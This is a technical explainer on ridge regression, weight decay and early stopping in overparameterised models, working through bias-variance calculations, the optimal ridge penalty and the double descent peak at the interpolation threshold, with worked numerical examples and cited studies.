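# Ridge penalties, weight decay and early stopping in overparameterised models

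## Overfitting and the three ways of limiting it

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the formula's outputs come close to the correct answers, or labels, on a set of examples. The training error is the average gap between outputs and labels on those examples. The test error is the average gap on new examples from the same source, and it is the error that matters to anyone using the model. A model overfits when further fitting lowers its training error but raises its test error, usually because it has begun to fit accidents of the training examples that will not recur.

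Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could. Three common techniques are the ridge penalty, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights; weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step; and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete. The traditional case for them was that a model with more parameters than examples will overfit unless something restrains it. Many modern neural networks complicate that case because they reproduce every training label and still predict well.

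### Five noisy points

Suppose the true rule is y = x, and someone measures y at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with errors of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the predicted and measured y, gives the straight line y = 0.1 + x. This line misses each point by 0.4 or 0.6, but it is only 0.1 away from the true rule at every x.

A fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, so exactly one such polynomial passes through all five points: y = 0.5 + x − (4/3)x² + (1/3)x⁴. Its training error is zero. At x = 1.5 it gives 0.69, where the true value is 1.5. At x = 3, just outside the data, it gives 18.5, where the true value is 3.

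A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including any errors in the labels. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which this is possible, here five coefficients for five points. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to interpolate; in linear regression, "overparameterised" means having more parameters than examples.

The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that when a model could have fitted any labels, zero training error is no evidence that it has found a pattern. Nor does it prove that the model has failed to find one. When labels are noisy and the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction q of new cases, an interpolating classifier has zero training error but a test error of at least q, however much data it trains on. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this argument in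 *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* to show why the classical guarantees, which bound the gap between the two errors, are not useful here.

### Linear regression and its many exact fits

The polynomial example is a case of linear regression, with powers of x as the inputs. In general there are n examples, each with d input numbers, or features. Stack the examples as the rows of an n × d matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The model of the data is

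y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds the d true coefficients and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². A fitted vector b stands in for β, and its prediction for a new example x is the sum of x's features weighted by b. The notation ‖b‖² means the sum of the squared entries of b, and ‖b‖, the norm, is the length of b.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the test error is ‖b − β‖² + σ². No predictor can reduce the σ² term. The average of ‖b − β‖² over training sets is the excess risk, and ‖β‖²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. In one of the paper's simulations, d is 500, ‖β‖ is 1 and σ is 0.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 4 and the lowest possible test error is 0.25. A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts zero has a test error of 1.25, so any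 fit with a higher test error is worse than no fit.

When d is at most n, there is ordinarily one least-squares solution. When d exceeds n, Xb = y is a system of n equations in d unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions. Adding a vector v with Xv = 0 to any exact solution gives another exact solution, because the predictions on the training data do not change. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes the exact solutions as a flat space of dimension d − n.

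With a sixth coefficient, for x⁵, infinitely many curves fit the five measured points exactly. The polynomial x(x² − 1)(x² − 4) is zero at all five, so adding any multiple of it to the earlier curve keeps the fit exact. Because this polynomial equals 120 at x = 3, an exact fit can predict any value there, such as 3 or a million, and the training data give no basis for choosing between these fits.

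Something other than the data has to settle which exact fit comes out, and in practice it is the training procedure. Gradient descent starts from some b and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the training error fastest:

b ← b + tXᵀ(y − Xb),

where t is a small step size. The vector y − Xb lists the current misses, so each step adds to b a weighted sum of the rows of X. If b starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of the training examples for ever. Only one exact fit has that form. Every other exact fit equals this one plus some v with Xv = 0, and such a v is at right angles to every row of X, so it can only add length. Gradient descent from zero thus converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm. Hastie and colleagues prove it for any step size up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, and *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the same argument for linear and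 kernel models.

The solution depends on the starting point as much as on the algorithm. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example at a time, ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point if the steps are small enough. When it starts from zero, this is the exact fit with the smallest norm. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows that gradient descent can reach any exact fit from a suitable starting point.

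The smallest-norm exact fit can still predict poorly: in the six-coefficient example it gives about 7.1 at x = 3, which is still far from 3. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports better results on real data. The smallest-norm exact fit to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified 1.2% of the test digits when computed with a kernel method (linear regression on a very large set of implicit features). Adding a ridge penalty did not improve this. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the test error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The norm ranks exact fits that use the same features, but it is a poor guide when the features change.

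### Bias, variance and noise

If we kept the inputs fixed, measured the labels many times with new noise, and refitted the model each time, the fits would vary. Variance is the size of that variation. Bias is the distance between the average fit and the truth, which would remain however many times we measured the labels. For squared error, test error is the square of the bias, plus the variance, plus the irreducible noise σ².

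At x = 3 in the five-point example, a flat line through the average label has a variance of only 0.2σ², but it is badly biased because its average prediction is 0 and the truth is 3. The sloping line has no bias and a variance of 1.1σ². The fourth-degree polynomial is also unbiased, since it can represent a straight line, but its variance is 251σ². With σ = 0.5, its typical error is about 8, so the 18.5 was only somewhat unlucky.

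Smallest-norm exact fits have a bias that is easy to overlook because they fit the data perfectly. If we remove the noise from the five labels, so that y = x exactly, and fit six coefficients, the true rule is an exact fit with a weight of 1 on x and 0 on every other term. Spreading the weight over x, x³ and x⁵ also fits the labels exactly, and it lowers the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.62. This smallest-norm fit predicts −8.4 at x = 3, where the true value is 3.

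Hastie and colleagues explain that the smallest-norm fit is a combination of the n training examples, so it can capture only the part of β that lies in an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional parameter space. If the features are independent standard normal variables, the squared bias is on average ‖β‖²(1 − n/d). With 100 examples and 200 parameters, the fit misses, on average, half of the signal (measured by ‖β‖²), even when the labels contain no noise.

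Regularisation reduces variance but adds some bias. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of each the model had without regularisation.

### The three controls

Ridge regression chooses the b that minimises

‖Xb − y‖² + λ‖b‖²,

where λ, the ridge penalty, sets the price of large weights. The answer is b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with I the identity matrix, and it is unique for every positive λ, even when d exceeds n. As λ grows the weights shrink towards zero; as λ falls to zero the answer tends to the ridgeless solution, which for d greater than n is the smallest-norm exact fit again. (Many papers, that of Hastie and colleagues among them, divide the first term by n. Their λ times n is the λ used here.)

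Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. With plain gradient descent on a linear model, the step becomes b ← (1 − tλ)b + tXᵀ(y − Xb), which is exactly gradient descent on the ridge objective. Weight decay and a ridge penalty are equivalent only under plain gradient descent, although the textbook Deep Learning with Python calls them "mathematically the same". With optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight, adding a penalty to the loss has a different effect from shrinking the weights directly.

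Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, without changing the loss function. In linear regression, weights initialised at zero grow towards the smallest-norm exact fit, so stopping early leaves them with a smaller norm than that fit. The number of steps therefore acts much like λ, with fewer steps giving stronger regularisation.

### The validation set

Somebody must choose the strength of each control, and training error is useless for this because it is lowest with no penalty and no early stopping.

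The usual way to choose the strength of a ridge penalty or weight decay is to keep some labelled examples, the validation set, out of training. One trains the model at several strengths and keeps the strength that gives the lowest validation error. Early stopping needs only a single run, in which one checks the validation error as training proceeds, saves the weights whenever the error reaches a new low, and returns to the best saved copy at the end. When data are scarce, one can use cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the validation set.

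A third portion, the test set, stays unused until every choice is final. Picking the run with the lowest validation error is a mild form of fitting to the validation set, so that run's validation error tends to be lower than its error on new data. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained Inception V3, a large image network, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Without regularisation, the network's test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and finished at 59.8%. They describe the difference as only a potential gain from early stopping, because they chose the best stopping point using the same images on which they measured accuracy.

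In what follows, a tuned penalty is the penalty that gives the lowest test error for a given model and dataset. A validation set is used to estimate it.

### When does holding back help?

*Deep Learning with Python* claims that practitioners training overparameterised networks always stop well short of the lowest possible training loss, and that a complete fit would not generalise at all. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues are hard to reconcile with these claims.

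"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (2016) reports experiments with a small version of Inception, which had about 1.6 million parameters and was trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With all the labels replaced by random ones, the network still reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 9.8%, which is chance. With the true labels and no regularisation of any kind, it again reached 100% training accuracy and classified 85.8% of the test images correctly. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew.

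So a network with ample capacity to memorise noise can still learn. What did weight decay add? Zhang and colleagues compared training with it and without it, and the answer varied a good deal:

| Network and data | Test accuracy without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 86.03% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10, randomly cropped images | 89.31% | 89.05% |
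| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 77.36% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 67.18% |

Weight decay's effect on test accuracy ranged from a slight loss to a gain of more than seven points. It did not reliably stop the networks from memorising. With weight decay on, Inception still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, while the small AlexNet no longer could. These runs compared a single strength of weight decay with none, so they may understate what a tuned strength can do. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation often helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good test performance.

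Ten years on, the explanation is still in dispute. Belkin and colleagues added a further puzzle in 2018 when they described double descent, in which test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again as models grow. A popular account holds that training favours simple solutions among the exact fits, with small norm as the standard example of simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual model to low test error, so the account lacks a proof where it needs one. Their objection is strong for neural networks but weaker for linear regression, where one can state how the data arise and then calculate the test error of the smallest-norm fit, the ridge fit and the early-stopped fit. The result depends on n, d, the noise and the direction of β, rather than on a vague notion of simplicity.

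Large models can fit noise perfectly. For linear regression, we can calculate exactly when regularisation lowers the test error and by how much, starting with the best value of λ.

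## How a ridge penalty works and how strong it should be

Arthur Hoerl proposed ridge regression in 1962 to fix a problem with least squares, and Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, worked out its theory. They had in mind data from physical and chemical processes, where the inputs often rise and fall together. Such data contain little information about the separate effect of each input, so least squares tends to give coefficients that are much too large, some with the wrong sign. To correct this, they added a small positive number to every diagonal entry of XᵀX before solving for the weights. The name comes from "ridge analysis", Hoerl's earlier method for studying quadratic functions, which uses similar mathematics. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, point to related work from the early 1960s on integral equations and ill-posed problems,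 where the technique is often called Tikhonov regularisation.

### From the penalty to the filter

The ridge objective ‖Xb − y‖² + λ‖b‖² is a smooth bowl in b, so its minimum lies where the gradient is zero:

Xᵀ(Xb − y) + λb = 0, or (XᵀX + λI)b = Xᵀy.

When d exceeds n, XᵀX has no inverse because some of its eigenvalues are zero. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ, so any positive λ gives a unique solution.

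Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that ordinary least squares gives exactly the ridge solution if we add d made-up examples to the n real ones, one for each feature. Each made-up example has the value √λ in its feature, zero in all the others, and a label of zero. These examples pull every weight towards zero, and with them there are always more examples than parameters.

The singular value decomposition of X gives better coordinates than the original features for seeing how hard the penalty pulls on each part of the fit. It finds d perpendicular directions v in the space of weights such that XᵀXv = sv, where s ≥ 0 is the squared singular value. Each s is the sum, over the training examples, of the squared length of the input along v, so it is large where the training inputs vary a lot, small where they hardly vary, and zero where they do not vary. When d exceeds n, at least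 d − n of the directions have s = 0.

Write b and the least-squares fit in these coordinates, and call their entries along one direction b and a. Because the directions are perpendicular, the ridge objective splits into a constant plus one small problem per direction:

s(b − a)² + λb².

The derivative is zero when s(b − a) + λb = 0, which gives

b = a · s/(s + λ).

So ridge regression keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares fit in each direction. With λ = 10, a direction with s = 90 keeps 90% of its fit, one with s = 10 keeps half, and one with s = 1 keeps about 9%. Where s = 0, the data do not determine a, and the penalty sets b to zero. A rule that keeps a set fraction of the fit in each direction is called a spectral filter. The fraction that the ridge filter keeps rises smoothly with s and reaches one half at s = λ, with no sharp cut-off.

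It makes sense to shrink the weak directions most. If c is the true coefficient along a direction, the least-squares value a equals c plus noise of variance σ²/s, so a direction with s = 1 has ninety times the noise variance of one with s = 90. The ridgeless solution uses the full least-squares value in both directions.

### Bias and variance along one direction

The ridge coefficient averages c · s/(s + λ) over repeated draws of the noise, so it falls short of the truth by c · λ/(s + λ). That is the bias. The filter also multiplies the noise by s/(s + λ), which cuts the variance from σ²/s to σ²s/(s + λ)². The expected squared error along this direction is the squared bias plus the variance:

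(λ²c² + σ²s) / (s + λ)².

Differentiating with respect to λ gives

2s(λc² − σ²) / (s + λ)³.

This is negative when λ is below σ²/c² and positive when λ is above it, so the best penalty for this direction is σ²/c², the value Hoerl and Kennard obtained in 1970. The best λ depends only on the noise and the true coefficient, not on the squared singular value s. Well-measured directions, which have larger s, still keep more of their fit because s appears in the filter.

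In the five-point example, the sum of the squared x values, s, is 10, the true slope is 1 and σ² is 0.25. The best penalty is therefore 0.25, and the filter keeps 97.6% of the least-squares slope. This reduces the expected squared error only from 0.0250 to 0.0244, because least squares already estimates a single slope well from five points.

The derivative also shows why a little shrinkage reduces the expected error. Near λ = 0 the squared bias grows like λ², while the variance falls in proportion to λ. Hoerl and Kennard proved that when X has full column rank, which requires n to be at least d, some positive penalty always brings the coefficients closer to the true ones, on average, than least squares does. Any positive penalty below σ² divided by the largest squared coefficient is small enough. Hoerl and Kennard also noted that the larger the true coefficients might be, the smaller the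 safe penalty, so choosing a penalty always involves some assumption about the size of β.

### One penalty for every direction

Each direction has its own best penalty, but ordinary ridge regression applies the same λ to all of them. For isotropic data, where the inputs have the same variance in every direction, we can find the best single λ exactly.

Nakkiran and colleagues take standard normal features, for which the excess risk is ‖b − β‖², the sum of the squared errors over the d directions. The directions v come from the random training inputs, and with isotropic inputs they are equally likely to point anywhere. The squared true coefficient along any one of them is therefore ‖β‖²/d on average. Putting this in place of c² and summing gives the expected test error:

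σ² + E Σ (λ²‖β‖²/d + σ²s) / (s + λ)²,

where the sum runs over the d directions and E averages over training sets. The derivative with respect to λ is

2(λ‖β‖²/d − σ²) · E Σ s/(s + λ)³.

The sum is always positive, so the sign depends only on the first bracket, and the error has a single minimum at

λ* = dσ²/‖β‖².

The result is exact for every n, every d and every β, without any assumption that the problem is large.

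In the 1/n convention, which divides the squared error by n, the best penalty is λ*/n, or d/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* and most later work state the penalty this way, and *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) calls it the standard scaling.

Keeping the penalty fixed in the 1/n form while collecting more data is equivalent to raising λ in proportion to n in the form used here. The bias may then not vanish, no matter how much data is collected. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* also makes this point for the case where d/n shrinks to zero.

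### What moves the best penalty

In the simulation with d = 500, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1, the best penalty is 500 × 0.25 / 1 = 125. Doubling σ to 1 raises it to 500, because noisier labels make the least-squares fit less reliable. Doubling ‖β‖ to 2 instead lowers it to about 31, because shrinking larger coefficients adds more bias.

The number of examples does not appear. With 250 examples or 5,000, the best penalty is still 125. More data increases the values of s, and the filter s/(s + λ) opens by itself. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derived formulas for the test error of ridge regression when n and d are both large. For isotropic features with the values above, the formulas give these excess risks (a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1):

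| Examples n | No penalty | λ = 125 | λ = 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.065 |

With 1,000 examples, the best penalty removes about 30% of the excess risk. With 5,000 it removes about 3%, so leaving it out would do almost no harm. The difference comes from the filter. For 5,000 examples, the values of s lie between roughly 2,300 and 8,700, so a penalty of 125 keeps at least 95% of the fit in every direction. For 250 examples, half the directions have s = 0 and the others range from about 43 to 1,460, so the same penalty keeps between 26% and 92% of the fit in those other directions. In every row, a penalty ten times too strong is worse than no penalty.

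Some evidence suggests that λ* also stays constant in settings the exact theory does not cover. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 500 random nonlinear features of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the best penalty appeared to stay the same as they varied the number of training images.

The role of d needs more care. The formula has λ* growing in proportion to d, but only if ‖β‖² stays the same, as it would if every added feature were useless. Added features usually carry some signal. Suppose that 1,000 independent features each account for an equal share of a total ‖β‖² of 1, that σ² is 0.25, and that the model uses d of them. The features left out behave like extra noise of variance 1 − d/1000, and the squared norm of the coefficients in use is d/1000. Then

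λ* = d(0.25 + 1 − d/1000) / (d/1000) = 1000(1.25 − d/1000).

The best penalty λ is 1,000 for a model with 250 features but only 250 for a model with all 1,000, because in this case the added features increase the signal and reduce the noise. Whether the best λ rises or falls with model size therefore depends on how the new parameters affect signal and noise.

Dobriban and Wager analyse ridge regression in the limit of a very strong signal. With isotropic features and more parameters than examples (d > n), tuned ridge explains at most a fraction n/d of the variance in the labels. The rest lies in the directions with s = 0, which no penalty can recover. In the same limit with fewer parameters than examples, the tuned penalty shrinks towards zero and ridge does no better than plain least squares. Tuning helps most when noise is substantial and n and d are of similar size.

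### The effective number of parameters

Ridge regression ordinarily leaves all d weights different from zero, so counting weights gives no idea of how flexible the fitted model is. The usual measure is the sum of the kept fractions:

effective number of parameters = Σ s/(s + λ).

At λ = 0, this sum equals the number of directions with s above zero, which is usually the smaller of n and d. It falls smoothly towards zero as λ grows. Timmermans and Alvarez call a family of such sums the regularised rank, and use it to calculate how much of the label noise a ridge fit absorbs.

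With a fixed penalty, the model becomes more flexible as the data accumulate. In the example with d = 500 and λ = 125, the effective number of parameters is about 180 with 250 examples, 412 with 1,000 and 487 with 5,000.

At the best penalty this number also determines the error. When λ = λ*, the expected squared error along each direction simplifies to σ²/(s + λ*), which equals (‖β‖²/d) · λ*/(s + λ*). Summing over directions gives

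excess risk = ‖β‖² (1 − effective number/d),

with the effective number averaged over training sets. For 250 examples that is 1 − 180/500 = 0.64, the value in the table. So with isotropic data and the right penalty, the share of the signal that the model misses equals the share of its parameters that the penalty has in effect removed.

### A Gaussian prior on the weights

The formula for λ* has a second derivation that involves no differentiation of test error. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we believe that each true coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that the label noise is normal with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a coefficient vector b given the data is proportional to

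exp(−‖y − Xb‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖b‖²/2τ²).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns this into ‖y − Xb‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖b‖², up to a constant. The most probable b is therefore the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ², as Hoerl and Kennard, and much later Hastie, explain. The most probable value of a normal distribution is also its mean, so the ridge solution is the posterior mean.

If the d coefficients have variance τ² each, ‖β‖² is about dτ². Substituting τ² = ‖β‖²/d gives λ = dσ²/‖β‖², which is λ* again. When the coefficients really come from this distribution, ridge regression at λ* has the lowest average squared error of any method, linear or not, because it gives the posterior mean. The prior on β does not change when more examples arrive, which is another way to see why the formula does not contain n.

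Hastie contrasts this with the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares and sets some weights exactly to zero. The lasso corresponds to a prior in which most coefficients are close to zero and a few are large. If β fits this prior, λ* is still the best ridge penalty for isotropic data, but ridge regression may no longer be the best method.

Nakkiran and colleagues stress that their result needs no prior, since it holds for each fixed β. The isotropy of the data replaces the prior. A prior can make the signal's direction random relative to the data, while isotropy makes the data's directions random relative to the signal. Either way, each direction has an equal expected share of ‖β‖².

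### Correlated features

Dobriban and Wager showed that the formula for λ* also holds when features are correlated and vary by different amounts, as real features do. They allowed any feature covariance, within mild limits, and assumed that the signal is spread at random, with every coefficient drawn independently with mean zero and the same variance. They had noticed that ridge regression often works well on problems such as classifying documents by word counts, where there are far more features than examples and no reason to think that only a few features matter. With n and d growing in proportion, the best penalty in the 1/n convention is again d/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio.

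The calculation for a single direction shows why. Correlated features change the values of s and how much an error along each direction matters for prediction, but both enter the derivative only as positive weights on the same bracket, λ‖β‖²/d − σ². The derivative is therefore zero at the λ that makes the bracket zero, whatever the weights are.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) report in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that Han and Xu extended the result in 2023 from random signals to most fixed ones. The formula was close at moderate sizes in simulations by Timmermans and Alvarez, which used noise variance 1 and random signals of length 1, so the formula gives λ* = d. With 100 examples and 90 features of unequal variance, the median best penalty was between 88 and 92. With 500 examples and 450 features, it was between 446 and 457. The formula was less exact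 with 20 examples and 18 features, where the best penalty was around 14 to 17.

The software library scikit-learn sets λ to 1 unless the user changes it. In the same simulations, with 450 features whose variances were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, that default gave a median test error above 5, compared with 1.3 for the best penalty and a noise floor of 1. But the formula for λ* depends on σ² and ‖β‖², which nobody knows in advance, and plugging in rough estimates can give a penalty far below the best one.

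### When the signal favours some directions

The formula fails when the signal favours some directions of the data over others. Timmermans and Alvarez treat this case for test inputs that are the same as the training inputs but have fresh noise in the labels. The best penalty then solves

λ = σ² · Σw / Σwc², with w = s²/(s + λ)³,

where c is again the true coefficient along each direction. The right-hand side is the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared coefficients. Since λ also appears inside the weights, one solves the equation by guessing a value, computing the right-hand side and repeating. They prove that this converges when the noise is small enough.

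For two directions with s = 100 and s = 1, noise variance 1 and ‖β‖² = 2, the simple formula gives λ = 1. The best penalty is about 2.2 if all the signal lies along the strong direction, because the weak direction then contains only noise and should be shrunk heavily. It is about 0.5 if all the signal lies along the weak direction. With more parameters than examples, a signal along the strong directions can instead lower the best penalty, to zero or even below.

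Once the symmetry is gone, the best λ can also depend on the number of examples, n. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in a simulation with 30 features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, where nearly all of the signal was in one low-variance feature.

Ridge regression can also penalise some directions more than others. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, studied which weighting gives the lowest test error when d exceeds n. In many settings the best weighting is the inverse of the signal's covariance, so the penalty on each direction is inversely proportional to the squared coefficient expected there. This extends the rule σ²/c² from a single direction to all of them. Using this weighting requires knowing far more about β than its length, which is why most people use a single λ.

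## Why test error peaks when a model can just fit its data

In the example with 500 features, unpenalised least squares has a lower excess risk with 1,000 examples than with 250, but the risk peaks in between. At 450 examples it is 2.35, more than twice the risk of a model that always predicts zero. It grows without limit as n approaches 500, the interpolation threshold, and then falls. The same peak appears at n = d when n stays fixed and d grows.

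### One example and one feature

When least squares fits a slope b to a single example with feature x and label y = βx + ε, it solves bx = y, so b = β + ε/x. If x = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the slope is wrong by 5, because dividing the noise ε by x makes it ten times larger.

Adding a second example at x = 1, measured without error, cuts the slope's error from 5 to 0.05. Adding a second feature also helps. If its value is 1 for the original example, the smallest-norm fit spreads the noise over two weights, changing them by 0.05 and 0.5. A ridge penalty of 0.25 cuts the error due to noise to 0.19, because the fit divides by x² + 0.25 instead of x², but the fit then keeps only 4% of the true slope.

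Without a penalty, test error is highest when the number of examples equals the number of features. From that point, adding data, features or a penalty reduces it.

### Why the fit becomes unstable at d = n

The least-squares coefficient along each direction has noise variance σ²/s, so on isotropic data the variance of the ridgeless fit is σ² times the sum of 1/s over the directions where s is above zero. One very small s can make this variance large enough to ruin the fit, and a small s is almost certain to occur when d is close to n.

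Suppose that n is at most d and that the features are standard normal. Fitting one label must not disturb the fit to the others, so it can change b only at right angles to all the other examples. Let h be the length of the part of an example that is at right angles to the other examples. An error ε in that example's label then moves b by |ε|/h, and summing over the examples gives a variance of σ² Σ 1/h².

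The other n − 1 examples leave d − n + 1 dimensions free, so h² is d − n + 1 on average. With d = 500, that is 251 for 250 examples, 51 for 450 examples and only 1 for 500 examples. At that point h² is the square of a single normal variable, which is often close to zero. Averaging 1/h² gives the variance exactly:

σ² n/(d − n − 1), for d greater than n + 1.

When n exceeds d, the same argument applies to the columns of X. The variance depends on the part of each feature that linear combinations of the other features cannot reproduce, and its average is σ²d/(n − d − 1). This average is infinite when n is within one of d.

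This also explains why more data can hurt. When there are fewer examples than features, a new example takes away one of the free dimensions, so every h gets shorter or stays the same. A new feature gives every example an extra coordinate, which can only make h longer, so variance falls again as the model grows past the threshold.

### The size of the peak

Hastie and colleagues give the limiting excess risk of the ridgeless solution when n and d are both large. With isotropic features and g = d/n, it is

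σ² g/(1 − g), when g is below 1,

‖β‖² (1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1), when g is above 1.

When g < 1, the only term is variance. When g > 1, the first term is the bias from the part of the signal that n examples do not determine, and the second is variance.

For 450 examples and 500 features, g is 1.11. The bias is then 0.1 and the variance is 0.25/0.111 = 2.25, for a total of 2.35. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of examples, with σ² = 0.25 and ‖β‖ = 1. The last column uses the corresponding formula for ridge regression at the best penalty, λ = 125.

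| Examples n | Typical smallest nonzero s | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 5.6 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| 450 | 1.3 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.0006 | no finite limit | 0.39 |
| 550 | 1.2 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 600 | 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Between 375 and 625 examples, the unpenalised fit has higher test error than always predicting zero. Its weights are much too large. At 450 examples, ‖b‖² is about 3.15, compared with 1 for ‖β‖².

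The penalty removes the peak because the ridge fit divides by s + λ, which is never below 125 when λ = 125. At n = 500, the direction with s = 0.0006 adds about 420 to the expected squared error of the unpenalised fit. The penalty shrinks the fit along that direction almost to zero, which removes nearly all of the noise but also loses a true coefficient whose square is about 0.002. The best-measured direction, where s is about 2,000, still keeps 94% of its fit.

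A weak penalty lowers the peak but doesn't remove it. With λ = 1, the excess risk at n = 500 is about 2.7. With the best λ, the peak disappears in this example, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the risk then never rises as examples are added.

### The peak needs noise

If the labels contain no noise, the formula for g > 1 reduces to ‖β‖²(1 − 1/g), which falls smoothly to zero as n rises to d. The small singular values remain, but there is no label noise for them to amplify.

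*Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) tested this separation on real data by reconstructing weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 grid cells, from readings at up to 200 locations. The model described each map as a mixture of 100 fixed patterns. The paper compared all 16 combinations of four choices: how to place the sensors, whether the maps contained anything beyond the 100 patterns, whether the readings were noisy, and whether to regularise.

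Without regularisation, the error usually spiked near 100 sensors, where the number of readings equalled the number of unknowns. When the maps contained only the 100 patterns and the readings had no noise, 100 or more sensors were enough to reconstruct the maps perfectly. Regularisation, essentially a ridge penalty, suppressed the spike in every case.

In the experiment, patterns that the model left out also acted as noise, as measurement error does, because the model was fitted to their influence on the readings as if it were signal. Left-out features have the same effect in regression.

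### When the larger model wins

In the table, d is fixed and n varies. Most discussions of double descent fix the data and enlarge the model, and for that one has to specify what the added features contribute. Hastie and colleagues consider features that bring in less and less new signal. Suppose that a model with d features misses a fraction (1 + d/n)⁻² of a total signal of size 1, and that σ² is again 0.25. Their formula then gives a ridgeless excess risk that

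- falls from 1 to 0.93 at d = 0.2n,
- rises above 5 at d = 0.9n,
- falls to 0.84 at d = 3n, its lowest value,
- climbs slowly back towards 1 as d grows further.

The best unpenalised model has three times as many parameters as examples, but this depends on how quickly the missed fraction of the signal falls as parameters are added. If that fraction is (1 + d/n)⁻⁵ instead, the lowest test error is 0.48, at about d = 0.4n, and the second descent reaches only about 0.75. The second descent brings the error down from the peak, but not necessarily below the first minimum.

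In the first case, a tuned ridge penalty at d = n gives 0.66, which beats the ridgeless fit at any size.

The second descent can also occur when labels are badly corrupted. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated regression with 50 training examples and up to thousands of features, and corrupted up to half of the training labels by adding 100 to each. In very large models, the smallest-norm exact fit predicted clean test data better than methods designed to resist outliers. The variance term σ²/(g − 1) helps explain this, because it shrinks towards zero as g grows, whatever the size of the noise. On isotropic data the fitted signal also shrinks, so a very wide model predicts values close to zero.

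### Who found it

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They drew it as a single curve in which test error follows the textbook U as model capacity grows, then falls again. They reported it for neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) demonstrated the effect in modern deep networks. Test error peaked both as models grew and as training went on, and in some cases more training data made it worse.

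*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the effect to 1989, when Vallet and co-authors trained classifiers by smallest-norm linear regression on artificial data and saw the error peak as the number of examples grew. Vallet's group also noted that regularisation helps. Opper and co-authors gave the first theory of the peak in 1990, and in 2000 Duin published curves on real data much like Belkin's. Some of this early work also found methods that show no peak, including the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

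The range of models and the link to modern practice were new in 2018. The cause of the peak is now settled for linear models but not for neural networks, and the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls a complete theory elusive.

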